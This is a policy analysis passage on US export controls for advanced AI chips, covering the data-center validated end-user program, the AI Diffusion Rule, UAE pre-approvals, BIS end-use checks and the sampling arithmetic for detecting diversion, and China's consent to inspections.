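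The agency expected ten applications and estimated that the paperwork for each would take 29.4 minutes. This was the standard estimate for its licensing system, and it cannot include the time needed to write a cybersecurity plan.

### Universal and national status

The October 2024 version lasted about three and a half months, until BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025. The new rule sorted more than 100 countries into tiers and limited how much computing power many of them could buy. It also divided data-center VEUs into two kinds (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could apply for universal status, a single authorization to build data centers almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. Other companies not headquartered in an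 arms-embargoed country could apply for national status, which covered only specified locations.

A company with universal status had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and a group of close allies, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud provider with the equivalent of one million H100s would therefore have needed at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 outside the allied group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as the UAE.

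National status came with a cap that rose over time to about 320,000 advanced GPUs in each country. Both kinds of company had to meet security requirements that included FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data.

These limits turned a program for vetting data centers into a way to decide where the world's AI computing power would be. A company with an excellent security plan and no suspicious customers could still reach its limit. One purpose of the rule was to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

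Chipmakers and foreign governments objected strongly to the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that Nvidia and AMD argued that the restrictions could push countries to buy from China instead. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Senate that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on the United States for AI. The European Commission complained that dozens of countries had been given "second-tier status". The dispute was about tiers and quotas, and hardly at all about whether officials should inspect data centers or see their customer lists.

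### From limbo to removal

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. But a press release cannot amend the EAR, so the text stayed in the regulations while BIS declined to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury observed that companies had to judge the risk themselves.

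The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the October 2024 version of the data-center program, so the program that remained on paper belonged to a rule that BIS had disowned. It's hard to see what an application would have achieved in the next 18 months. BIS removed the program on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that set the new threshold for remote access. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS stated there that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Katten lists the program and the country tiers among the things that disappeared with the Diffusion Rule.

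No approval is on record, though any should appear in the EAR, where BIS had promised to name each approved data center and its location. Katten's and Holland & Knight's accounts of the removal don't mention any operator that lost its status. Some companies may have applied, since BIS does not publish applications, but the original program was in force for only a few months and required a foreign government's involvement. Nothing suggests that BIS removed the program because an approved operator had broken the rules.

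### Individual licenses for Gulf buyers

BIS turned to individual licenses for very large foreign purchases, and the Gulf states wanted to make some of the largest. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized American companies to sell the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a state-backed AI company in Saudi Arabia. It said both buyers had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements. The department did not publish those requirements in detail, though it had published the requirements for data-center VEUs.

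Some conditions had nothing to do with diversion. The licenses that let Nvidia and the chipmaker Cerebras sell to the two countries reportedly required buyers to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. A matching investment may help the American economy, and it gives the buyer something to lose, but it doesn't show who is using the chips.

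In early 2026 the Commerce Department considered turning this approach into a general rule. Its draft would have given quick approval to sales of up to 1,000 GB300 chips. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have needed authorization before applying for a license, and would have had to disclose their business activities and accept on-site inspections. For 200,000 chips or more in one country, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and the operator would have had to invest in the United States. The proposal kept several parts of the data-center program, including the inspections and government assurances, but tied them to the size of the purchase. The department withdrew the draft in March.

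### Pre-approved companies in the UAE

The UAE then received its own form of prior approval. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in force since July 10, 2026, allows certain buyers there to receive advanced chips without a license. They include UAE government agencies (but not state-owned companies), G42 and its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is not on the list, but BIS promised to look favorably on license applications involving it.

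BIS justified this partly by the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and partly on political grounds. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for a recent US military operation and its renewed promise of matching investments. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who can visit sites.

Other companies can ask to join the list. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* sets out the procedure, which is much lighter than the one for data-center VEUs:

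| | Data Center VEU (October 2024) | UAE approved list (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What BIS approves | Named data centers | Named companies and government agencies |
| Who decides | Commerce, Defense, Energy and State | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser |
| What BIS considers | Detailed disclosures on customers, security and suppliers, and host-government assurances | US national security and foreign policy interests, including the company's ability to comply and its track record |
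| Regular reports | Twice a year, on equipment, use and customers | None set by the rule |
| End of approval | No fixed date, but BIS could revoke it | April 6, 2027, for G42 and Core42, unless BIS decides otherwise |

The most important difference is that BIS validated specific data centers under the earlier program, whereas the UAE list names companies. An inspector sent to a validated data center would have known which building to visit and what equipment the operator had reported. On the UAE list, the address column for G42 and Core42 contains only the word "reserved", and the American companies have no address column. BIS may know more from earlier licenses, but the rule does not require these companies to say where the chips are.

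A sale is exempt from the license requirement only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, but the purchaser and any intermediary don't have to be. A reseller that claims to be buying for Core42 could therefore be a company that BIS has never examined, and the exporter has to make sure that Core42 is the recipient. Approval also doesn't override controls based on how a buyer uses the chips, so an approved company still needs a license to give Chinese customers more computing power than the November threshold allows.

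Unusually, the approvals of G42 and Core42 on the UAE list lapse on a set date unless BIS acts. The companies have 270 days to become "U.S. companies", and if they don't, they must apply like anyone else to stay on the list. Under the original VEU program, BIS was supposed to review each company every six months, but an approval stayed in force unless the committee withdrew it. The 270-day condition concerns corporate nationality, so the companies could meet it without showing anyone how they use their chips.

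### One deep review or many licenses?

The main argument for prior approval is that officials who review each sale separately can easily miss problems that would show up in a review of the whole data center. A license officer who sees an order for 500 servers can assess whether that order is plausible. Officials granting prior approval also see the data center's power supply, customer list and full inventory, so they can assess whether it needs that many servers. They can keep checking, because the operator must send them reports for as long as it has the approval. Under the November rule, by contrast, the seller investigates the data center before the sale, and the operator is responsible for most later changes.

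A company that expects to buy chips for ten years also has a good reason to turn away a suspicious tenant if accepting that tenant could end its right to buy them easily. A company with a single license has much less to lose, at least until it needs another.

The program would have placed considerable demands on foreign cloud providers. Every six months, a provider would have had to give the US government the names of its customers and a description of what each was doing. Some customers would have objected, particularly foreign governments and banks. The provider would also have had to hand over detailed plans of its network and security. An operator planning a few large purchases could reasonably prefer an individual license. Even in 2007, when the demands were lighter, suppliers often kept using licenses they already had.

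Another objection is that the data-center program would have delayed exports, though it was too short-lived to test this. Four departments had to agree, and a foreign government had to negotiate with two of them. Washington and Beijing took 19 months to settle the terms for visits. The UAE might have moved faster, since it badly wants American chips and already hosts a BIS officer. In a country less interested in cooperating, getting the assurances could easily have become the slowest part of an application.

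The more serious worry is that a smuggler could have tried to abuse an approved operator's name by bribing its staff, buying a stake in it or placing orders on its behalf. The rules partly guarded against this by requiring the operator to report material changes and limiting shipments to approved sites. But both safeguards depend on someone noticing violations, and officials tend to look less closely at companies they trust. In 2007 the committee skipped its site visits because it trusted the companies.

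BIS expected about ten applications, and these problems are easier to manage with ten operators than with hundreds. A program of that size could have covered the largest foreign data centers, where a single bad approval would matter most. It would have done little directly about a shell company ordering a few hundred servers, because such a company would never apply. BIS would still have had to catch it through licenses and visits, using whatever staff time the program saved.

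## How is an on-site check done, and how many would be enough?

An end-use check begins when a BIS analyst picks a shipment, sometimes years after the goods left the United States. A US embassy arranges for an officer to visit the buyer, and a supervisor at BIS grades the result. Eleven officers abroad do most of these checks for all dual-use goods, and BIS has declined to calculate how many checks it needs. As a rough estimate from sampling theory, checking a few dozen randomly chosen machines at one data center would reveal any large gap, provided that the operator couldn't prepare for the visit. Finding a few dishonest data centers among many honest ones takes far more visits, or good information about where to go.

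### How BIS chooses a shipment

BIS analysts, called export compliance specialists, search shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers and destinations. They propose checks, which a supervisor approves. Checks also cover sales that needed no license, so a specialist can pick a server that a Singaporean company bought in 2025 even though no official reviewed the sale.

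BIS's selection of shipments to check is not very systematic. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It found that most of the specialists interviewed didn't know about BIS's written targeting priorities or didn't use them. One specialist searched for shipments that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. None had done a risk assessment, and they kept no records of the analysis behind their choices. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

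The audit is about Russia, but BIS has one process for all goods, so these weaknesses probably affect AI chips too. A five-year search window is poorly suited to chips, because five years after a sale an honest operator may have scrapped or resold a server, and a smuggler's customer will have had most of the benefit from it.

After a supervisor approves a check, the specialist asks the exporter for the license and its conditions, the export declaration, the airway bill or bill of lading, the purchase order or invoice, and a description of the product. BIS doesn't require specialists to obtain these documents, and the documents may not list serial numbers. Without serial numbers, an officer can count servers but can't tell whether they are the ones that were shipped.

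### Asking for permission

American officers have no legal power to enter a building in another country, so a check depends on the company's cooperation and at least the tolerance of its government. According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, the request normally comes from the US embassy or consulate, and in some countries from the host government. The request letter identifies the transactions that BIS wants to check. Local officials may also take part. In June 2025, American officials visited Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

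An honest company has good reasons to agree, since it has little to hide and the Commerce Department notes that a successful check makes later license reviews easier. But a dishonest company learns from the letter which shipments it will have to account for. Asking the host government first may add days or weeks of warning, and officials there may want to protect a large local employer.

If a government blocks a check, BIS puts pressure on the company. Since October 2022, BIS has started proceedings to add a company to the Entity List if its government is still preventing the check 60 days after BIS put the company on the Unverified List. BIS adopted this policy when China had not allowed a check for more than two years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*. The policy is harsh on honest companies, which can lose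 access to American goods because of their government's decision, but without it a diverter could benefit indefinitely from its government's refusal. The November 2026 rule also gives some governments a reason to cooperate, because chip licenses for five countries now depend partly on whether they do.

### What the officer looks for

Export control officers make most of the visits. They are BIS special agents who serve in US embassies and consulates as members of the Commerce Department's Foreign Commercial Service. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), an officer needs to establish whether the company is what it claims to be, whether it received the goods, and whether it still has them, has used them up or has sent them abroad. If the sale had a license, the officer also checks whether the company has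 complied with the license conditions.

The officer would first check that the address contains a working data center with enough power and cooling for the servers, and that the company named in the end-use statement runs it or rents space there. Delivery notes, customs entries and invoices should show that the servers arrived and that the buyer didn't sell them on. The officer would then find the racks and compare the serial numbers on the machines with the exporter's list. Servers that are running and connected to a network are much better evidence than sealed boxes in a warehouse, which may be about to be shipped elsewhere.

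BIS has published no procedure for on-site checks of AI servers. For a second report in 2026, auditors consulted the June 2011 edition of its guide to conducting checks, which is more than 11 years older than the controls on AI chips. How thoroughly an officer inspects a data center may therefore depend on the officer's technical knowledge and the time available.

The officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating, and the supervisor who decides the rating often sees little else. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that in 111 of the 157 checks it reviewed, the specialists had not put the shipping records or the evidence from the visit into BIS's case system. For seven checks they could not find any documents, including the trip report. If an officer photographed 40 serial numbers but the photographs never reached the file, the supervisor could not confirm that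 the numbers matched the shipping records.

### Grades and consequences

BIS gives each check one of three ratings:

| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS staff should do |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The company can account for the goods and is using them as declared | Close the case |
| Unfavorable | Signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorized use | Put the company on an internal watch list and open a lead for investigators |
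| Unverified | The officer could not finish the check, for example because the company could not be found, refused access or could not show where the goods went | Put the company on the watch list and consider it for the public Unverified List |

Officially, a favorable rating means that the buyer is fully complying with the rules. Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official, told Senate staff that it means only that BIS detected no violation. That definition is closer to what a visit can establish.

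About a quarter of checks end in a rating of unfavorable or unverified, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Most of these are probably unverified, meaning BIS couldn't find out what had happened. In the Russia audit, officials rated 94 of 676 checks unverified and 38 unfavorable.

BIS examines later license applications from companies on the watch list more closely, so the list has little effect on a buyer that doesn't need a license. Until November 2026, most Southeast Asian buyers of AI servers didn't need one. The Unverified List is more useful in such cases because exporters can see it. They cannot use license exceptions (standing permissions to ship certain goods without an individual license) for a company on the list, and they need a signed statement from the company for each shipment.

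After an unfavorable check, BIS agents from the nearest American field office also visit the exporter to find out what it knew. If the exporter was unaware of the violation, the agents explain it and tell the company to be more careful, which BIS calls trying to "knowledge them up". After that, an exporter that ships to the same customer again will find it hard to deny that it had knowledge in the legal sense.

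The Russia audit found that these steps were not always taken. Specialists had opened no lead for 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks. They had left 15 of the 94 unverified parties off the watch list and took a long time to add some others, in one case 706 days. BIS put only 8 of the 94 on the Unverified List. One officer reported that a company did not answer requests for a check and had no office in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it.

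BIS guidance gives specialists 10 days to submit a favorable result to a supervisor and 5 days to submit an unfavorable one. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that 99 of 642 checks approved for China and Hong Kong were still open, some after several years, and that officers had never carried out 23 of them. The case system cannot send reminders, so supervisors have to open each case to see whether it is late. BIS agreed to improve its monitoring after this audit and another.

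### Eleven officers, 1,840 checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists eleven officer positions: two in Beijing, two in Frankfurt, and one each in Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki. An analyst works in Ottawa. Each officer covers a region. The Singapore office, for example, provides information on trade controls in Singapore, Malaysia and Australia. Brazil has no office, and Indonesia and Thailand don't appear under any office. Of the five countries that the November 2026 rule singled out for diversion risk, only Singapore has an officer.

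Two-person teams from the United States, called Sentinel teams, visit places that no officer covers. A team usually does 25 to 30 checks in a week, or five or six each working day. That may be enough time to find out whether a company exists and has a particular machine, but it isn't enough to travel to a large data center and go through its racks. The teams have no budget line of their own, so BIS has to find money for each trip elsewhere. Staff of the International Trade Administration, whose usual job is to promote American exports, also do some checks. In a report on firearms exports, GAO warned that neither agency had guidance on keeping export promotion separate from the checks.

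The number of checks has risen quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did more than 1,100 in over 50 countries in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*, and more than 1,500 in 2023, then a record. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the latest reported, it did 1,840 in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Officers abroad did about 88 percent of these. If all eleven positions were filled, they averaged about 147 checks each, or nearly three a week, in addition to investigations, talks with local governments and advice to companies.

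Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before export, when a visit can still keep chips from reaching a shell company. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one pre-license visit for every 565 applications. Now that sales to Malaysia and Thailand need a license, BIS has many more opportunities to make these visits.

The number of the checks that involved AI chips is not public. The enforcement summary in the annual report divides the checks by type but not by product. Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) describes a 2025 law that requires BIS to report to Congress each year on end-use checks connected to companies on its lists. These reports may reveal more about some checks, but they would not cover diverters that BIS hasn't yet listed.

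BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that he hoped to increase the number of overseas officers from 12 to 30 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). The 12 presumably includes the analyst in Ottawa. A House bill would require at least 20 (Export Compliance Daily, *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS*, 2025). For fiscal year 2027, BIS asked for 40 more, as part of a budget that would nearly double to $450 million (Mondaq, *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*).

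Some hiring has begun. The International Trade Administration's *Regional Criminal Investigator (Export Control) Officer Job* (2026) advertised positions in Paris, Panama City, Riyadh, Johannesburg and Seoul. A post in Riyadh would help with checking Saudi Arabia's large chip purchases, but none of the five is in Southeast Asia. The first tour lasts two years, so an officer who spends months learning how local companies and officials work will soon have to apply for an extension or leave.

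### How many checks would be enough?

In its May 2026 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that the number depends on changing priorities and on where officers can get access, and that an arbitrary target would encourage them to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets annual targets. One of its official goals for the period to September 2025, published in *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology*, was to increase the number of checks.

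BIS is right that the number of checks is a poor goal, because officers can raise it by visiting nearby companies and leaving quickly. But the Inspector General had asked how many checks would reduce the risk sufficiently, and BIS could estimate that if it first decided how much diversion it wanted to be able to detect.

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the chips in a country is missing and that officers look for chips chosen at random from a complete list. The chance that any one of them is present is 1 − *f*. The chance that all *k* chips in the sample are present is (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

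1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

For a 95 percent chance, *k* must be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *f*), or about 3 ÷ *f* when *f* is small. The fractions and other inputs in the examples below are invented for illustration.

| Share of chips missing | Random chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 29 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of chips, and it is accurate as long as the sample is a small part of that total. Checking 299 chips therefore works about as well for a country with a million as for one with 50,000. A random sample of 299 from a million chips is only 0.03 percent of them, but it would very probably include at least one missing chip if 1 percent were missing. The Inspector General criticized BIS for checking less than 1 percent of exported items, and BIS answered that most exports are outside its jurisdiction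 or pose little risk. Neither argument settles whether BIS does enough checks. BIS's checks don't give the same assurance as a random sample, because BIS doesn't choose them at random.

Many chips could have been smuggled even if a check finds none missing. If officers find all 59 chips in a sample, they can be fairly confident that less than 5 percent of the total are missing. In a country with 100,000 chips, 5 percent is 5,000 chips, or 625 eight-chip servers. To be as confident of detecting 100 missing chips there, officers would have to check nearly 3,000.

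Smugglers usually take whole servers, as in the cases that US prosecutors have brought, so eight chips in one server count as a single draw. If 5 percent of the servers are missing, an officer who checks all 64 chips in eight servers has only a 34 percent chance of finding a gap. To have a 95 percent chance, the officer needs to check 59 servers.

A missing chip has not always been diverted. Operators send servers out for repair and move them between buildings. If an honest operator has 1 percent of its chips in a repair shop, a sample of 299 will include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. BIS would need repair records and a second visit to distinguish this from theft or resale, and those also take staff time.

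### Finding the right building

A sample spread over a whole country could send officers to dozens of addresses, so in practice they first choose which sites to visit. Imagine 200 data centers with controlled chips, five of which are diverting them. If officers visit 20 at random, the chance that they miss all five is:

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177 × 176) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.59

If 5 of 200 data centers are dishonest and officers visit 20 at random, they have about a 41 percent chance of visiting at least one of the 5. A 95 percent chance would take 90 visits, nearly half the sites. Checking more chips at each site doesn't make up for visiting too few sites, because an officer can check every serial number at 20 honest data centers and learn nothing about the other 180.

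These figures also assume that a visit to a diverting site always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, 20 visits have a 23 percent chance of catching anyone. Repeating the checks improves the odds. If every visit to a diverting site exposed it, visiting a new random sample of 20 sites each year would catch at least one of the five within three years about 80 percent of the time, although by then the diverted chips could have trained several generations of AI models.

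Ninety visits a year would be about 5 percent of the checks that BIS does now. Each would last longer than the average check, since reading 59 servers at an assumed two minutes each would take about two hours, plus travel, interviews and paperwork. Even so, BIS could probably cover large data centers well by adding a few officers to its current eleven. The thousands of smaller buyers and resellers are much harder to cover, because each one adds another site to check.

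### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculation assumes a complete list of chips and their current owners, a random choice of which chips to check, short notice before each check, and serial numbers that nobody can copy. BIS can't yet rely on any of these.

No complete list of sites exists, though a chip registry has been proposed to create one. Existing sales records and reports to BIS don't reliably show where a server goes after its first buyer resells it. If two of the five diverting data centers in the example were missing from the list, 20 random visits to the other 198 would have a 27 percent chance of reaching at least one of the remaining three. If all five were missing, visits to listed sites would find none of them.

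The sites visited are no longer a random sample if they depend on where officers can travel. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023 BIS did five checks related to Russian diversion in Armenia and none in Georgia, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, although exports by four American chipmakers to Armenia were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021. Suppose officers can reach only half of the 200 data centers, and four of the five diverters are in the other half. Twenty random visits then have a 20 percent chance of including a diverter. The same problem arises inside a building if the operator decides which racks the officer sees, because 59 servers selected by the operator are very weak evidence about the rest.

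Advance notice gives an operator time to borrow chips to replace missing ones. If a data center declared 1,000 chips and has 800, a random check of 14 would probably reveal that some are missing. If the operator borrows 150 chips before the visit, only 5 percent are missing that day, and the same check has roughly a 51 percent chance of finding a missing chip. If it borrows 200, counting chips will reveal nothing. The borrowed chips would have the wrong serial numbers, but the officer could detect this only if they had a list of the correct ones.

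An operator could pass even a comparison of serial numbers by copying the labels. Suppose 5 percent of the servers are missing and the operator has replaced four-fifths of them with convincing copies. Only 1 percent now appear to be missing, so a sample of 59 has a 45 percent chance of finding a gap instead of 95 percent. Officers could make copying harder by having the operator switch on a machine and then reading the identifiers from the chips themselves. Comparing lists from different sites would expose a duplicated serial number, but only if officers visited both sites, and they are unlikely to see an original that is in Shenzhen.

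### Random visits or suspicion?

BIS chooses its checks by suspicion, whether from a tip, an intelligence report or a specialist's judgment. This is a sensible way to catch diverters if the suspicion is well founded. Return to the 200 data centers, and suppose that BIS has a risk score that flags 40 of them. The table shows the chance that 20 visits reach at least one of the five diverters, depending on how good the score is:

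| How BIS chooses 20 sites | Four of the five diverters are flagged | None of the five is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 from the flagged sites | 95% | 0% |
| 15 flagged and 5 others at random | 87% | 15% |
| 20 at random from all sites | 41% | 41% |

A good score more than doubles the chance of success, but a bad one is worse than no score. Scores can also get worse over time as smugglers learn what BIS considers suspicious. For example, a smuggler who knows that BIS treats a lack of chip purchases before October 2022 as a red flag can buy an older company with a suitable history. The mixed strategy gives up a little accuracy when the score is good but keeps some chance of success when the score is bad. It also prevents buyers from being sure they can avoid a visit by looking ordinary.

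Unlike random selection from a list, tips can lead officers to a warehouse that no exporter has reported. They may come from an employee, a competitor or a leaked contract. But they tend to arrive after someone has noticed missing servers, and competitors sometimes have reasons to invent tips.

Random checks can also measure how common diversion is, which checks based on suspicion cannot do. BIS says its Russia-related checks are effective because almost 20 percent of them ended badly. But specialists looked for suspicious shipments, so the figure is a poor guide to exports in general. It also doesn't show that the specialists chose well, because BIS has no random group to compare them with. If 5 percent of random checks ended badly, the specialists would be finding problems at about four times the rate expected by chance. If 20 percent did, they would be doing no better than chance, and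 BIS would have a much larger problem than its eleven officers could handle.

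## Why have end-use checks in China been rare?

BIS can check a buyer in mainland China only if MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, agrees, and China allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022. It began allowing them after BIS threatened to put companies on the Entity List if their governments blocked visits, and BIS completed more than 130 checks in China over the next year. The need for consent is the main reason checks have been rare, but BIS also has only three officers for mainland China and Hong Kong. And since the most powerful AI chips could not lawfully go to China after October 2022, there was little licensed AI hardware to check. There may be more now that BIS considers licenses for chips such as the H200.

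### An agreement to visit

American officials began making end-use checks in China after President Clinton's June 1998 summit in Beijing. The Commerce Department announced the 100th check in 2000, a rate of three or four a month. But in January 2004 GAO reported that some countries, "most notably China", limited American visits to the places where dual-use goods had gone. Kenneth Juster, then head of BIS, argued that the bureau needed routine checks in China to license exports based on a buyer's good faith, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. wants more assurance of export compliance from China*.

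The two commerce ministries reached an "end-use visit understanding" on April 21, 2004. The Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) presents it as an exchange in which the United States would get agreed procedures for visits and a way to raise problems, and China could expect to buy more American high technology. That October, Juster told reporters that visits were going ahead on the agreed schedule "without any resistance" and had found no diversion.

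BIS requests a visit and the Chinese side schedules it. The stated purpose is to confirm that the intended recipients of controlled dual-use goods are using them as intended. In its 2004 announcement, the Commerce Department did not specify how much notice BIS must give, how long MOFCOM may take to reply, or whether Chinese officials accompany the Americans. The department notes that US export rules separately require a MOFCOM End-User Statement for many licensed sales.

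These terms suit a licensed sale to a declared Chinese buyer. They fit a smuggled server much less well, because its holder was never the intended recipient and no Chinese official signed a statement about it. BIS can still ask to see the server, but MOFCOM could reasonably answer that the understanding doesn't cover it.

Even when a sale is covered, MOFCOM can prevent a check by delaying it. *Tech war*, a November 2022 South China Morning Post report by Che, cites an unnamed source who said that the Chinese side often denied or postponed visits, blaming Covid-19 controls or conflicting schedules. Some of these reasons were surely genuine, since China's Covid restrictions were among the strictest in the world. But a postponement with no deadline has the same effect as a refusal, because the officer never sees the goods, and the company can truthfully say that it has not turned anyone away.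 A year's delay also gives a dishonest buyer plenty of time to move AI servers.

### The objections on each side

The United States complains that China benefits from licensed trade but obstructs the checks meant to make it safe. Former BIS officials say MOFCOM has a history of obstructing the checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China*. MOFCOM issues the End-User Statement that supports a license and also decides whether an American officer may verify it.

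China objects to end-use checks partly on grounds of sovereignty, because foreign officials enter companies in China to enforce their own country's law. A 2007 MOFCOM rule bans hosting foreign export-control officials without the ministry's permission. Washington would probably also insist on giving permission if Chinese officers wanted to inspect an American factory that uses Chinese gallium, a material whose export China now restricts.

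Beijing also objects to the controls themselves. Many countries agree on some dual-use controls, but the United States introduced its October 2022 chip restrictions on its own, and Beijing called them "bullying" intended to contain its technology. A Chinese ministry that helps verify compliance is helping a rival enforce a policy that Beijing considers hostile. Thea Kendler, a senior BIS official, acknowledged in testimony to Congress that China portrayed the controls as an attempt to restrain its economic growth, but said that BIS had considered only national security and foreign policy (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, 2023).

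The dispute over chips cannot explain why China allowed no checks in the two years before the chip controls. The broader dispute over export controls may have contributed, since roughly 400 Chinese parties were already on the Entity List when the Biden administration took office. But China accepted more than 130 checks in the year after the chip controls began, when its complaint about unilateral controls was stronger than ever. China therefore seems willing to compromise on its objections if blocking checks has serious enough consequences.

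### Sixty days, then sixty more

BIS raised the price on October 7, 2022, the day it announced the chip controls. Its new policy has two steps:

1. If a government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS begins the process of putting the company on the Unverified List.
2. If the government is still preventing the check 60 days after that listing, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

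The two waiting periods add up to about four months. When each period ends, officials still have to make the listing, and an Entity List addition also needs the approval of a committee from four departments.

BIS also put 31 Chinese organizations on the Unverified List that day, which gave them until December 6. They included Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's leading maker of memory chips. Che reported in November that Chinese organizations were contacting American officials to ask for checks and that the BIS staff at the embassy in Beijing had suddenly become busy. One official planned a trip to Wuhan, where Yangtze Memory is based. On December 6, BIS head Alan Estevez said he had seen a "change in attitude" at MOFCOM but would not say whether BIS had checked any particular company.

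The policy probably worked because delay now hurt the Chinese company instead of BIS. Yangtze Memory had far more influence over MOFCOM than the American embassy did, and now had an urgent reason to use it. BIS did not have to prove that the company had done anything wrong, or that MOFCOM's scheduling conflict was an excuse. By contrast, GAO found in 2004 that a company could fail a check and still receive an export license.

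China abandoned its "zero-Covid" policy in December 2022, which made travel easier and removed one of the usual reasons for postponing visits, so some checks might have resumed even without the listing threat. But companies began calling the embassy in November, before the restrictions ended. The threat probably started the change, and the reopening then made it easier to complete so many visits.

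The threat of being added to the Entity List did not work everywhere. Kevin Kurland of BIS said in written testimony that BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, as Export Compliance Daily reported in January 2024. Russia was already under sweeping export controls, so its companies had little American trade left to protect. The same problem arises with the most suspicious Chinese buyers. More than 700 Chinese parties were on the Entity List by December 2023, so BIS could not threaten to add them.

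### How many checks?

The most complete figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. They combine mainland China and Hong Kong, and count checks that BIS approved after a shipment, including 23 that nobody carried out. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Post-shipment checks | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Exports per check |
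|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1,565,597 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2,067,020 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2,023,405 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1,907,162 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1,786,369 | 10,300 |

The auditors describe this as less than 1 percent of exports. Over the five years it was about 0.007 percent, or one check for every 14,600 exports. But most exports to China are of little concern to BIS, so a comparison with licensed trade is more informative. Kendler testified that BIS and other agencies reviewed 5,064 applications to export to China in 2022 and denied or returned about 26 percent, which leaves roughly 3,700 approvals. There were 62 checks in a slightly different 12-month period, or about one for every 60 approvals. Some of those checks probably concerned goods that needed no license, which would make the true ratio lower.

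The combined figures for 2021 and 2022 include 146 checks, which seems to conflict with BIS's statement that China allowed none. Officers probably did most of those checks in Hong Kong, where BIS has its own officer.

The best evidence for the mainland is what officials told Congress. Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's head of enforcement, said that the bureau had completed more than 90 checks in about seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily. Kurland later said that it had completed more than 130 in the first year. On those rounded figures, the pace fell from about 13 checks a month to about 8 over the rest of the year, which would be consistent with officers working through a backlog. In fiscal year 2024 the combined number of checks in China and Hong Kong fell by 27 percent, while exports fell by only 6 percent, and the auditors did not investigate why.

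The most recent public count for China is the 174 checks in the year to September 2024, and nobody outside government knows how many of them were on the mainland. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* does not break its worldwide total down by country. The new yearly reports to Congress that Akin describes would not necessarily lead to a public figure for China either.

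### Consent, staff and hardware

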